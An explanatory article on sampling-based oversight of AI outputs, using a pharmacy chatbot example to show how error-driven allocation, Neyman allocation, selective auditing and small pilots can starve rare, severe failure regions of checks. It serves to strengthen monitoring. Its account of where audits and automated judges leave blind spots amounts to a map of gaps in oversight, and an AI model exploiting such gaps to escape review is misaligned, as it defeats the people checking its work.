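# Why checking where errors have already appeared can miss rare catastrophic failures

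## What is being checked, and what counts as a rare catastrophic region?

AI systems often produce far more output than anyone can inspect. Their overseers examine a sample and judge the rest by it, often looking hardest where earlier inspections found mistakes. This works well for frequent mistakes, but it can miss a small group of inputs on which the system fails badly, because the mistakes found elsewhere may never lead an inspector there. The problem is older than AI, and much of the mathematics comes from engineers who have worked on it for decades to estimate how often a structure or a program will fail.

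Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to answer customers' written questions, and the system sends a million replies a month. A pharmacist can review 10,000 of them. Each review is a *check*, a costly, trusted examination of what the system did with one input. In other settings, a check might be a test or a simulator run. The 10,000 reviews are the pharmacist's *budget*, and the pharmacist has to decide which replies to review. Ye and Lyu (2026) study a closely related problem in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, where AI makes cheap predictions for many tasks, its reliability varies by task, and all the tasks share a limited supply of human labels.

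The pharmacist can sort the questions into *regions*, which are sets of similar inputs, such as questions about opening hours, refills, side effects or medicines that clash. A region's *mass* is the probability that an input drawn from normal use falls in it. Normal use is described by a probability distribution called the *nominal distribution*, which here is the mix of questions that customers really send. Software engineers call it the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that two people can run the same program and meet different failure rates because one often sends inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. A region's mass likewise depends on who the users are. Questions about chemotherapy drugs might be one in ten thousand at a high-street pharmacy and one in ten at a hospital. The nominal distribution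 also has to be estimated. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, wanted the probability that a self-driving car crashes in ordinary traffic. They first had to build a model of ordinary traffic from highway recordings, and the accuracy of their crash probability depends on the accuracy of that model.

Suppose the chain now adds a second AI model that grades all million replies at low cost. If the grader passes a reply that the pharmacist finds to be wrong, that is a *discrepancy*, a difference between what the system or a low-cost evaluator reports and what a trusted check finds. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) counts data-labelling errors this way, as disagreements between the AI's label and a human's reference label. The trusted check is necessary because a model can be confidently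 wrong. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* that a model cannot detect such errors itself, so the correction has to come from outside. The trusted check can also be wrong, because, as Zhao notes, any procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred can miss some failures and flag acceptable answers.

### How a tiny region can hold most of the loss

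*Severity* is the harm that one failure does. Expected loss is the probability of a failure times its severity, added up over regions:

expected loss = Σ (mass of region) × (failure rate inside it) × (severity of a failure there)

The EU's AI Act also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page doesn't specify how to combine them.

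This example uses invented numbers for two regions. The system gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong, and each wrong reply causes the customer a wasted trip, which counts as one unit of harm. Another 100 questions a month concern one dangerous combination of medicines. The system gets half of those wrong, and each wrong reply does 1,000 units of harm.

| Region | Replies per month | Failure rate | Failures | Severity | Expected loss per month |
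|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 999,900 | 1% | 9,999 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Dangerous pairing | 100 | 50% | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

The dangerous pairing accounts for 0.01% of the mass and about half a percent of the failures, but 83% of the loss. A manager who looks only at the number of errors would conclude that the system's main weakness is opening hours.

The result depends on the figure of 1,000, which is a judgement. Some people would refuse to put a poisoning and a wasted trip on the same scale. Zhao allows for this by using separate severity categories, each with its own failure probability. The arithmetic of sampling is the same within each category.

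Rarity alone is no reason to check a region. Adams's study of faults in IBM software found a large class that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao puts this class at about a third of the observed faults, while an earlier paper with Zhao as lead author, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), puts it at over 60%. In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A 5,000-year fault must therefore do a thousand times the harm of a five-year fault before the two matter equally. Most rare faults do far less harm than that. A rare catastrophic region has a tiny mass but is so severe that its expected loss rivals or exceeds that of the common errors.

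### What a random sample costs

The plainest way to choose replies to check is simple random sampling, which gives every reply the same chance of selection. The sample then follows the nominal distribution, and its share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the share in normal use, regardless of where the pharmacist expects errors. In the example, 10,000 random checks would include about 100 ordinary errors and, on average, one reply about the dangerous pairing.

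The cost of measuring a rare failure this way follows from a short calculation. Score each check 1 if it finds the failure in question and 0 if it doesn't. If the failure has probability p, the score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). What matters for a rare failure is the *relative* error: an estimate that is off by a tenth of a percentage point is fine when the true rate is 1% and worthless when the true rate is 0.005%. So divide the variance by the square of the mean:

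p(1 − p) / p² = (1 − p) / p

This is the relative variance of one check. Averaging n independent checks divides it by n, so to bring the typical relative error down to ε the overseer needs

n ≈ (1 − p) / (pε²)

For small p this is close to 1/(pε²), the form O'Kelly and colleagues give. Halving the probability of the failure doubles the number of checks needed.

Measuring the rate of ordinary mistakes (p about 0.01) with a typical error of 10% takes about 9,900 checks, which just fits the pharmacist's budget. Measuring the rate of failures on the dangerous pairing (p = 0.00005) with the same typical error takes about two million checks, twice the number of replies the system sends in a month. In both cases the pharmacist has to see about 100 failures, but the rare ones take much longer to turn up. The formula doesn't include severity, so measuring the rate of replies that could kill someone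 takes as many checks as measuring the rate of equally rare spelling mistakes.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, show that (1 − p)/(pδε²) samples are enough to estimate the failure probability p to within a fraction ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound comes from a rather loose inequality, but a sharper one would not remove the need for many samples when failures are rare. Arief and colleagues show that if the expected number of failures in the sample, n × p, shrinks towards zero, the estimate becomes almost certain to miss the target.

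### Finding a failure and measuring it

The pharmacist might only want to know whether the system ever gives dangerous advice about pairs of medicines. A single failure would show that it does, and finding one takes 20,000 random checks on average, a hundredth of the two million needed for a good estimate. *Discovery* means finding that a kind of failure exists, and *estimation* means measuring how probable it is.

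*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the two tasks for machines such as cars and aircraft. Discovery is a search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system break a stated safety property, or for the most probable such sequence. Estimation computes the expected frequency of such violations when disturbances occur with their real-world probabilities. Zhao compares discovery to a driving instructor, who makes the pupil repeat the difficult manoeuvres, and estimation to an examiner, who follows a set protocol meant to resemble normal driving.

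A method that is good at discovering failures can be bad at estimating how often they occur, because it finds them by searching outside normal use. Suppose the pharmacist writes 200 awkward questions about pairs of medicines and the system gets 60 wrong. The search has found many failures, but the 30% failure rate applies only to the pharmacist's own questions, and no customer population sends that mix. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI policies, encourages this kind of search but requires every reported figure to be computed under a declared distribution, so that nobody mistakes "failures were found" for "failures are likely". Importance sampling can in principle reweight the results of a skewed search into a valid estimate, but Arief and colleagues warn that finding more failures does not by itself make the estimate better than one from plain random sampling.

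*Falsification*, the search for individual failures, often converges on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leaves others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). That may be enough for an overseer who only wants to know that the system can fail, but not for one who wants to know all the ways it can.

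Random sampling, by contrast, gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate but is unlikely to find any particular rare failure. However, Zhao and colleagues report from the software-testing literature that no formal proof shows targeted testing to be better at finding faults, and that it may do worse than random draws from normal use under conditions that are "not especially unusual". They note that targeted tests can also be used to estimate the overall failure rate if the tester knows how probable each group of situations is and how inputs are distributed within it.

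### Regions with and without warning signs

Targeted search helps when the cases around a failure indicate that it is near. A failure region with this property is *signposted*. For example, two simulated aircraft that pass within 600 feet of each other have not collided, but the tester can look for changes that narrow the gap further. Corso and colleagues describe how a graded measure of safety, such as the distance of closest approach, lets testers use optimisation instead of blind search; without one, random search for a rare failure can be hopeless.

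There can also be signs of where an AI's prediction errors lie. In *FALCON-Discover*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) looked for confident errors by classifiers on seven tabular datasets. They ranked predictions by signs of trouble, such as high confidence despite few similar training examples, or a prediction that shifted when they altered the input slightly. On some datasets the errors clustered where these signs conflicted, and the ranking found far more of them than ranking by confidence did for the same number of predictions reviewed. On others the effect was weak, or there were too few errors to judge. They concede that, without further assumptions, no method can offer a useful guarantee of identifying such clusters from a finite set of held-out data.

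A failure region is *isolated* when nearby behaviour does not indicate that it is there. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, tested a search algorithm on a two-dimensional problem with twenty small, closed failure regions scattered among safe inputs, plus one large open region further out. The algorithm learned only "safe" or "failed" from each check, and it classified unchecked points by their nearest checked neighbours. In the run shown, it hit nine of the twenty small regions. Points inside the other eleven had safe neighbours, so the algorithm classed them as safe and never checked them. It estimated the failure probability as 0.0336, less than half the true value of about 0.073. Chance determined which regions it found, but once a check had landed in a region, mapping the rest of it was easy. Failures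 were not rare overall in this problem, at 7% of the probability, but the search still missed regions that were small, scattered and surrounded by safe inputs.

Isolation also depends on what the checker records. The same test problem has an underlying numerical score, and Vořechovský suggests that a smooth model fitted to the scores could classify unchecked points much better than their neighbours' pass-or-fail results do. Similarly, a pharmacist who only marks replies right or wrong may miss a warning that would be obvious if they also reworded each question and checked whether the advice changed.

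Warning signs can also mislead. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed a system with two ways to fail, one about 110 times as probable as the other. The safety score stayed almost flat for most of the way towards the likelier failure and fell steadily towards the less likely one. Subset simulation, a standard method that approaches rare failures through a series of progressively less safe conditions, followed the falling score and gave a failure probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, when the true value was about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) explain that the method's samples can also become trapped in one part of the space when there are several failure regions.

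A small, severe region is hard to find when it is also isolated from other errors. If the system also made mistakes about similar medicines, the pharmacist could find the dangerous pairing by checking near those errors. But if all its other advice is sound, past checks contain no clue, and the pharmacist learns of the problem only when a check happens to land on it. Random testing needs more samples to find a region with less mass, as *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) sets out. If the pharmacist chooses a whole month's checks at random, on average one will land on the dangerous pairing, and half the time the system's reply to that check will be correct.

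## Why send checks where errors have already been found?

Simple random sampling does not use what the pharmacist has learned from earlier reviews. If replies about side effects were wrong twenty times as often as replies about opening hours, it seems wasteful to keep reviewing both at the same rate. *Discrepancy-driven allocation* gives a larger share of the checks to regions where earlier checks found discrepancies, or where a model predicts them. This has a good mathematical case when an overseer wants to know how often the system goes wrong overall, and there is a formula for how far to take it.

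### The most precise average

Suppose the pharmacist sorts the questions into *strata*, which are regions fixed in advance, and picks replies at random within each one. The estimate of the overall error rate is the average of the strata's error rates, weighted by each stratum's share of all replies. Write W for a stratum's share, σ for its standard deviation (roughly, how far a single result tends to fall from the stratum's average) and n_h for the number of checks it receives. As long as the checks cover only a small part of each stratum, the variance of the estimate is

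variance = Σ W²σ² / n_h

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, work out what one more check is worth. Adding it to a stratum that already has n_h checks lowers the variance by

W²σ² / [n_h(n_h + 1)]

The first few checks in a stratum are therefore worth a lot and later ones much less. They show that an overseer who starts with one check per stratum, and then always adds the next check where it lowers the variance most, ends up with the best possible allocation at every budget. With many checks, this procedure evens out the ratio Wσ/n_h across the strata, which means that

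n_h is proportional to W × σ

This rule is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. With n checks in total, it reduces the variance to (Σ Wσ)²/n.

σ links past errors to the number of checks. If checks are scored 1 or 0 as before, and a share p of the stratum's replies are wrong, then σ = √(p(1 − p)). This grows with p until half the replies are wrong, so up to that point a stratum with more errors gets more checks. Beyond it σ shrinks, because a stratum where the system nearly always fails is easy to measure.

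For example, two strata might each hold half the replies. The system gets about 1% of replies wrong in one and 20% in the other, so the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.4. The pharmacist has 1,000 checks.

| How the pharmacist splits the checks | Checks in the 1% stratum | Checks in the 20% stratum | Variance | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 500 | 500 | 0.000085 | 0.92 points |
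| Neyman allocation | 200 | 800 | 0.0000625 | 0.79 points |
| In proportion to errors found | 48 | 952 | 0.000094 | 0.97 points |

With n checks, the variance is 0.085/n under proportional allocation and 0.0625/n under Neyman allocation, which is about 26% lower. A pharmacist using proportional allocation would need 1,360 checks to get the same variance as Neyman allocation gives with 1,000.

In the last row, sending twenty times as many checks to the stratum with twenty times as many errors gives a worse estimate than ignoring the errors altogether, because the remaining 48 checks are too few to measure the other half of the replies. The formula contains a square root, so when errors are rare, a stratum with a hundred times the error rate should get only about ten times as many checks per reply. Morikawa and colleagues also divide each stratum's allocation by the square root of the cost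 of a check, so a stratum whose checks cost four times as much gets half as many.

### Correcting a cheap grader

*Prediction-powered estimation* combines the pharmacist's checks with the AI grader's scores for all million replies. It starts from the grader's average and adds a correction, which comes from the replies that the pharmacist has also checked:

estimate = (grader's average over all replies) + (average of the pharmacist's score minus the grader's score, over the checked replies)

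If the grader passes too many bad replies, the second term corrects for this on average. The first term covers so many replies that it has almost no sampling error, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. The correction's variance is the variance of the difference between the two scores, divided by the number of checks. When the grader is good, the scores differ little, and a few checks give a precise estimate. When the grader is bad, the estimate is less precise but still correct on average. A refined version multiplies the grader's scores by a weight, which can fall to zero if the grader is useless. In large samples, this version is never less precise than using the pharmacist's checks alone.

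Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tried this on R-Judge, a collection of 568 conversations with AI assistants. Human experts had marked 52.5% of the conversations as risky and the rest as safe. The estimate from a language model judge's verdicts was 65.5%, and confidence intervals based on those verdicts alone missed the true figure far too often. In each of 1,000 trials, Merad and colleagues then hid all but 100 of the expert labels and combined those 100 with the judge's verdicts. The resulting estimates were as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 expert labels alone.

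Neyman allocation still applies, except that σ now measures how much the *grader's error* varies within a stratum instead of how much the system's performance varies. The pharmacist should therefore send more checks to the strata where the gap between the grader and the trusted check varies most, which is the exact form of discrepancy-driven allocation. A steady gap needs few checks. If the grader scored every reply in a stratum 0.1 too high, one check would be enough to find the correction, though it would take a few more to be confident that the error was steady.

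Ye, Lyu and Tao define a task's "rectification difficulty" as the variance that remains after the best use of the AI's prediction. When tasks also differ in importance and cost per label, the best number of labels for each task is proportional to √(importance × difficulty / cost).

### How much it saves

Compared with proportional allocation, Neyman allocation lowers the variance of the estimate by the variance of the strata's standard deviations, divided by n. In the example above, the standard deviations 0.1 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.0225, which is the gap between 0.085 and 0.0625. If all strata are equally variable, Neyman allocation saves nothing. In the experiments of 2026, the savings ranged from almost nothing to about half.

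Benchmarks suit such experiments because the right answers are already known. Researchers can hide them, reveal a few and compare the resulting estimate with the truth. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, did this with four benchmarks of text and image questions. They estimated how well a large model did, using a smaller model to decide which of the large model's answers to check. The smaller model answered every question ten times. Liu and colleagues sorted the questions into five strata by how much its answers varied, and used that variation in place of the unknown σ. Across 3,000 simulated repeats, their method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average). On MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 academic questions, it needed 144 labels to match the precision of 200 randomly sampled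 ones.

Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of sorting the questions into strata from the effect of moving checks between strata. On MMLU-Redux, stratifying and then sampling in proportion to size brought the squared error down to 91% of what random sampling gave, averaged over five budgets. Moving checks towards the less consistent strata brought it to 84%, and knowing the true standard deviations would have brought it to 83%. So the allocation reduced the error about as much as the sorting did. The allocation was also mild, because they added a constant to the formula to keep the easiest stratum from losing its checks. With that constant, no question could be more than about 1.7 times as likely to be checked as any other.

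Morikawa and colleagues tested an adaptive method that estimates the standard deviations as the labels come in. They used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, and stratified it by a model's confidence. The squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with an equal number of labels in every stratum, and within about 8% of the error with perfectly known standard deviations.

Ye, Lyu and Tao found that the benefit of their adaptive method depended heavily on the data. In a simulation of 100 survey questions of widely varying difficulty, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. They also tested it on a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, in which GPT-4.1-mini had predicted how each person would answer. There the saving was at most 4.5%. Below about 1,650 labels the equal split was more accurate, mainly because early labels could make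 a question look easier than it was. The hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, but the number of labels should grow with the square root of difficulty, so it needed only about three times as many. The gains were much larger when Ye, Lyu and Tao made the questions differ in importance and cost as well, with errors up to 40% below those of the equal split.

The survey also shows that a discrepancy isn't always the AI's fault. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers agreed with their own answers from an earlier wave at 0.817, while the AI's predictions agreed with people's answers at 0.757. The AI also tended to do worse on questions that people answered less consistently. An overseer who follows discrepancies will therefore use some of the budget on questions where the trusted answer is inconsistent. This is still correct for estimating an average, since noisy answers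 need more averaging, but it distracts from finding faults in the AI.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a case where Neyman allocation barely improved on allocating labels in proportion to stratum size. They stratified GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by the model's stated confidence, and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each stratum got the same number of labels, 2.46 under proportional allocation, and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Most answers fell into a few large strata, so nearly all the improvement over equal allocation came from giving the small strata fewer labels.

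Using a model as the grader doesn't reliably reduce the number of human labels needed either. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. Measuring the judge's error rates took fewer human labels than checking randomly chosen answers directly in only six of those pairs, even under assumptions that favoured the judge. This doesn't count against prediction-powered estimation, because their method uses the human labels only to learn how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. But it does show that a judge can be right most of the time and still be of little use for measuring accuracy. For example, a judge that accepts almost every answer will look accurate whenever the model it judges is usually right.

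*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest savings. The goal was to pick the best of several customer-service set-ups. A language model scored every case, and a human audit cost twenty times as much as an automated score. In simulations with four set-ups, identifying the best one cost as much as 1,552 automated scores on average when every case had the same chance of an audit, and 809 with Neyman-style audits. Savings were 48% to 50% across three levels of difficulty. On a real task of classifying support tickets, the method picked the best model in all 40 trials, and the paper reports a 90% cut in audit costs.

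Ao and colleagues also prove that if the judge's bias differs from one set-up to another, no number of automated scores can reliably identify the best set-up, so some human audits are unavoidable. They prove too that if audits go mostly to cases that look doubtful, a plain average of the audited cases can stay wrong however many there are, because it mostly reflects the doubtful cases. Auditors can correct this by recording each case's chance of being audited and weighting the case by the inverse of that chance, so that a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of being audited.

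With these weights, the best audit probability is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error. If the average squared error in one group of cases is five times that in another, the overseer should audit the first group √5, or about 2.2, times as often. Even a steady error raises the best audit probability, because the number of audited cases varies by chance and each one has a large weight.

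### Limiting the errors that get through

So far the aim has been to measure the error rate, but an overseer may care more about catching errors before they reach anyone. The algorithms in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* are designed for this. Each AI decision comes with a confidence score. In the simplest version, an expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and a small random share of those above it. An error found above the threshold raises it sharply, and an error found below lowers it slightly. If the overseer accepts that 10% of errors will escape and spot-checks 5% of the confident decisions, it takes 170 errors found below the threshold to offset the increase from one error found above it.

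If errors keep occurring at a steady rate and the expert is always right, the share of errors that escapes review settles at the overseer's chosen target. This holds in whatever order the errors arrive and however poor the confidence score is, though a poor score means more reviews.

The researchers tested three versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of 7,040 responses to harmful requests, about 30% of which human reviewers had judged unsafe. GPT-5.4 voted eight times on whether each response was safe, and the share of "safe" votes was the confidence score. The score averaged 0.83 for safe responses and 0.05 for unsafe ones, so reviewers could concentrate on the responses most likely to be unsafe. All three versions kept the share of missed unsafe responses close to the target with less reviewing than random audits would have needed. On StrongREJECT, a smaller set that includes attacks designed to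 fool automated judges, two of the three missed slightly more unsafe responses than the target allowed.

### What an average can hide

These methods guarantee an accurate average or a limit on an average error rate, but neither guarantee applies to any particular region. The selective-auditing algorithms can also limit uncaught errors as a share of *all* decisions. A 1% limit over a million decisions permits 10,000 uncaught errors. If one region contains 1,000 of those decisions, the system could get all of them wrong without any expert noticing and still reach only a tenth of the limit.

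Limiting the share of errors that escape is stricter, but it has the same weakness. The pharmacy's system makes 10,049 errors a month, 50 of them on the dangerous pairing. A guarantee that at most 1% of errors escape allows 100 to get through, and those could include all 50. The pharmacist would then catch 99% of the errors, but over 80% of the harm would remain. If the system gave low confidence scores to its replies about the pairing, the pharmacist would review them all. The danger is a type of question where the system gives high confidence scores to wrong replies, and Choi and colleagues warn that focusing on low-confidence outputs can underrepresent such errors.

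An accurate estimate of the overall error rate can still miss a rare, dangerous failure. If the system stopped making mistakes on the dangerous pairing, its overall error rate would fall by 0.005 percentage points. An estimate from 10,000 random checks is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points, twenty times the size of that change. Merad and colleagues similarly caution that a valid confidence interval around a badly chosen measure provides little information about the underlying harm.

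Choi and colleagues distinguish between what checks show directly and what an overseer can infer from random sampling. After 10,000 checks on a million replies, the other 990,000 could in principle all be right or all be wrong. Random selection makes either extreme extremely unlikely for the replies as a whole, but it rules out very little in a region that received one check or none.

The pharmacist could ask for a separate guarantee on the dangerous pairing, but that guarantee is weak when there are few errors to learn from. With a 5% spot-check rate and 50 errors, the proven bound on the share of errors that escape is at least 40 percentage points above the target.

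A better answer is to measure harm instead of counting errors. When every error counts the same, Neyman allocation gives the dangerous pairing about five of the 10,000 checks. If the pharmacist scores each reply by the harm it does, with 1,000 units for a dangerous error, σ for that stratum rises from 0.5 to 500. The formula then gives about 3,300 checks, far more than the 100 replies in the stratum, so the pharmacist should review every one. But this works only if the pharmacist has already made the pairing its own stratum and knows how much the harm varies within it. The pharmacist can't learn that variation from past checks if none of them has found a failure there.

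## How does a region stop receiving checks?

The pharmacist usually has to use the first checks in a dangerous stratum to learn how much the harm varies there. If those checks happen to find nothing, or if the allocation rule ignores severity, the stratum can face *starvation*, meaning it gets too few checks for anyone to find or estimate its failures within the budget.

Suppose the pharmacist puts all questions about combinations of medicines into one stratum, C, and all other questions into another, A. The numbers in this example are again invented.

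| Stratum | Replies per month | Error rate | Errors | Loss per error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all other questions) | 999,000 | 10% | 99,900 | 1 | 99,900 |
| C (combinations) | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

C accounts for 0.1% of the replies but about 83% of the expected loss. Its error rate is lower than A's, so someone who compares error rates will look at A first.

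### A pilot that finds no errors

Neyman allocation needs each stratum's standard deviation, which the pharmacist doesn't know. A common solution is to run a *pilot*, a small first round of checks, and put the estimated standard deviations into the formula as if they were exact. Say the pharmacist checks 20 replies in each stratum. The chance that all 20 from C are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If they are, C's estimated standard deviation is zero. A stratum's share of the checks is proportional to its estimated standard deviation, so C gets no more checks if the pilot found at least one error in A.

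Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, analyses the same problem in experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group. If a yes-or-no outcome has probability q, a pilot with M observations shows no variation with probability

q^M + (1 − q)^M

Any finite pilot has some chance of showing no variation in a group's outcomes, however variable they really are. When this happens in only one group, the formula assigns everyone in the main experiment to the other group.

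Yamin also ran simulations based on four published field experiments, and measured how much higher the variance was under each allocation than under one based on the true standard deviations. With a pilot of 30, the average increase from relying on the pilot was infinite in six of nine set-ups, because some runs left a group with no observations. In the stratified set-up, the increase reached 72%. A fixed, balanced allocation that ignored the pilot never raised the variance by more than 5.6%, so adapting could have gained little in these experiments.

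A larger pilot would help. With 90 checks in C, the chance of finding no errors falls below 1%. But the right size depends on C's error rate, which the pharmacist is running the pilot to learn.

Updating the estimates after the pilot doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. If the pilot overstates a stratum's standard deviation, the stratum gets extra checks, which bring the estimate down. But if the pilot estimates it at zero, the stratum gets no more checks and the estimate stays at zero. Ye and Lyu compared methods that update the allocation after every label with one that fixes it at the end of a pilot. They point out that a short pilot fixes the shares using noisy estimates, while a long one leaves less of the budget to allocate. Updating after every label avoids this trade-off, but it can only correct the estimate for a stratum that is still getting checks.

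Several methods can keep a stratum from losing all its checks. The procedure in *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods* (2007) makes at least one draw from every stratum at each step. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) uses an even split between two groups if either has an estimated standard deviation of zero. A fixed minimum share also works, but Yamin shows that no single minimum suits every case, because a high one wastes the information in a good pilot and a low one gives weak protection against a bad pilot.

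Yamin's own rule takes a confidence interval for each standard deviation and uses its midpoint in the Neyman formula. A rough calculation shows how this would help C. If C's true error rate were 14%, 20 checks would still find no errors about 5% of the time, so a clean pilot doesn't rule out a rate that high. The standard deviation at that rate is about 0.35. The midpoint between zero and 0.35 is about 0.17, fairly close to the true value of 0.22.

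### Counting every error the same

As with the dangerous pairing, C would get few checks even with perfect estimates if the pharmacist counted every error equally. The true standard deviations are 0.30 in A and 0.22 in C, but A has 999 times as many replies, so C gets about 7 of 10,000 checks. There is a 70% chance that those 7 find no errors. This allocation is right for estimating the overall error rate, because C has almost no effect on it.

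If the pharmacist scores replies by loss instead, C's standard deviation is 10,000 times as large, about 2,180, while A's is still 0.30. C's share of the checks rises to 88%, or about 8,800. C has only 1,000 replies, so the pharmacist should check all of them and use the other 9,000 checks on A. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) derives the general solution, which is to check every item in any stratum where the formula allocates more checks than there are items, and to divide the remaining budget among the other strata by the same formula.

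With 7 checks in C, the estimate of C's monthly loss is typically off by about 820,000 units, when the true loss is 500,000. Checking every reply in C takes 993 more checks and removes that error. Taking those checks from A raises the typical error in A's estimated loss only from about 3,000 units to about 3,150.

If the pilot finds no errors in C, weighting by severity doesn't add any checks there, because C's estimated standard deviation is zero and multiplying it by 10,000 still gives zero. A better pilot doesn't help much either if every error counts the same, since C would still get only 7 checks. The pharmacist has to fix both faults. Using 0.17 as C's standard deviation and multiplying it by 10,000 would again lead to checking every reply in C.

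### When past finds choose the next check

The pharmacist might skip the formula, keep a log of errors found, and send checks to each stratum in proportion to its logged errors. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a rule like this for software that tells police where to patrol. Their model is an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each area of a city. Each round has three steps:

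1. Draw a ball at random and put it back.
2. Send the patrol to the area with that colour.
3. If the patrol discovers an incident, add another ball of the same colour.

The patrol discovers incidents only in the area it visits. If an area has a share x of the balls, and a patrol there discovers an incident with probability d, a round adds a ball for that area with probability x × d. The number of balls therefore depends on both how much crime there is and how often the police have looked.

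Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. On average, each area then gains balls in proportion to the balls it already has, so the split has no tendency to return to half and half. It eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting counts and on luck in the early rounds. The long-run share follows a Beta distribution with the two starting counts as its parameters. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. With ten of each, the long-run share typically ends up about 11 percentage points from an even split. If the urn starts with 10 balls for one area and 30 for the other, the first area will get a quarter of the visits on average, even though the two areas have the same crime rate.

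If a visit discovers an incident 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other, the second area gets all the visits in the long run, whereas a split in proportion to the crime rates would give it about 52%. The difference compounds because each discovered incident brings further visits to the same area, and those visits discover new incidents 10% more often in the second area than in the first.

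When the rates are this close, the second area takes over extremely slowly. Its count has to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of the first area's balls to the second's falls by half. Over any realistic period, the starting counts and early luck matter more than the difference between 10% and 11%. A wider gap makes this happen much faster. Suppose the pharmacist used this rule for A and C, whose error rates are 10% and 5%, and started with ten balls for each. By the time A had 1,000 balls, C would have about 100, and C's share of the checks would have fallen from half to about 9%. That share would keep falling even though C causes most of the harm.

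#### Reports from outside

Police also hear about crime from residents, and a pharmacy hears about bad advice from customers and doctors. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports can weaken the feedback loop but can't remove it completely. To see why, let r₁ and r₂ be the rates at which residents report incidents in the two areas, whether or not a patrol visits, and let w be the weight of a report compared with an incident that the patrol discovers. The first area's share of visits, x, settles where its share of the new balls equals its share of the existing ones:

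x = (x·d₁ + w·r₁) / (x·d₁ + (1 − x)·d₂ + w·(r₁ + r₂))

If patrols discover incidents at the same rate in both areas, x settles at r₁/(r₁ + r₂), and even a small weight on reports keeps luck from determining the long-run split. If the discovery rates differ, the split depends on the size of that weight. Suppose the discovery and reporting rates are both 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, so the first area should get 47.6% of the visits.

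| Weight of a report | First area's long-run share of visits |
|---|---|
| Same as a discovery | 46.4% |
| One tenth | 36.6% |
| One hundredth | 8.9% |
| No reports | 0% |

Reports help only if they reflect the real differences between the areas. In a later paper, *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), Ensign and colleagues assume that residents are equally likely to call the police however heavily the police patrol their area, though they concede that this may not always be accurate. In the pharmacy, a customer who is given the wrong opening hours will know it at once, but one who falls ill after mixing two medicines may never connect the illness with the advice.

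#### Correcting the record

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard some of the discoveries. When a patrol discovers an incident, the system ignores it with a probability equal to that area's share of the visits. An area that gets 90% of the visits therefore keeps a tenth of its discoveries, and one that gets 10% keeps nine tenths. The chances that a round adds a ball for each area become

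first area: x × d₁ × (1 − x)

second area: (1 − x) × d₂ × x

Both contain x(1 − x), so the balls now build up in the ratio d₁ to d₂, and the visits settle at the 48-to-52 split. The correction changes only the data that go into the crime-prediction software, so the software itself can stay the same. In simulations using data from Oakland, California, the correction prevented the runaway loop. It is a version of the inverse weighting that Ao and colleagues use for audits.

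Like that weighting, the correction works only if every area keeps some chance of a visit. If x is zero, the patrol makes no discoveries in the first area, so there is nothing to reweight. This could easily happen to C. If the pharmacist starts the urn with the errors from the pilot, and the pilot found none in C, the urn contains no balls for C, so the pharmacist will never draw one.

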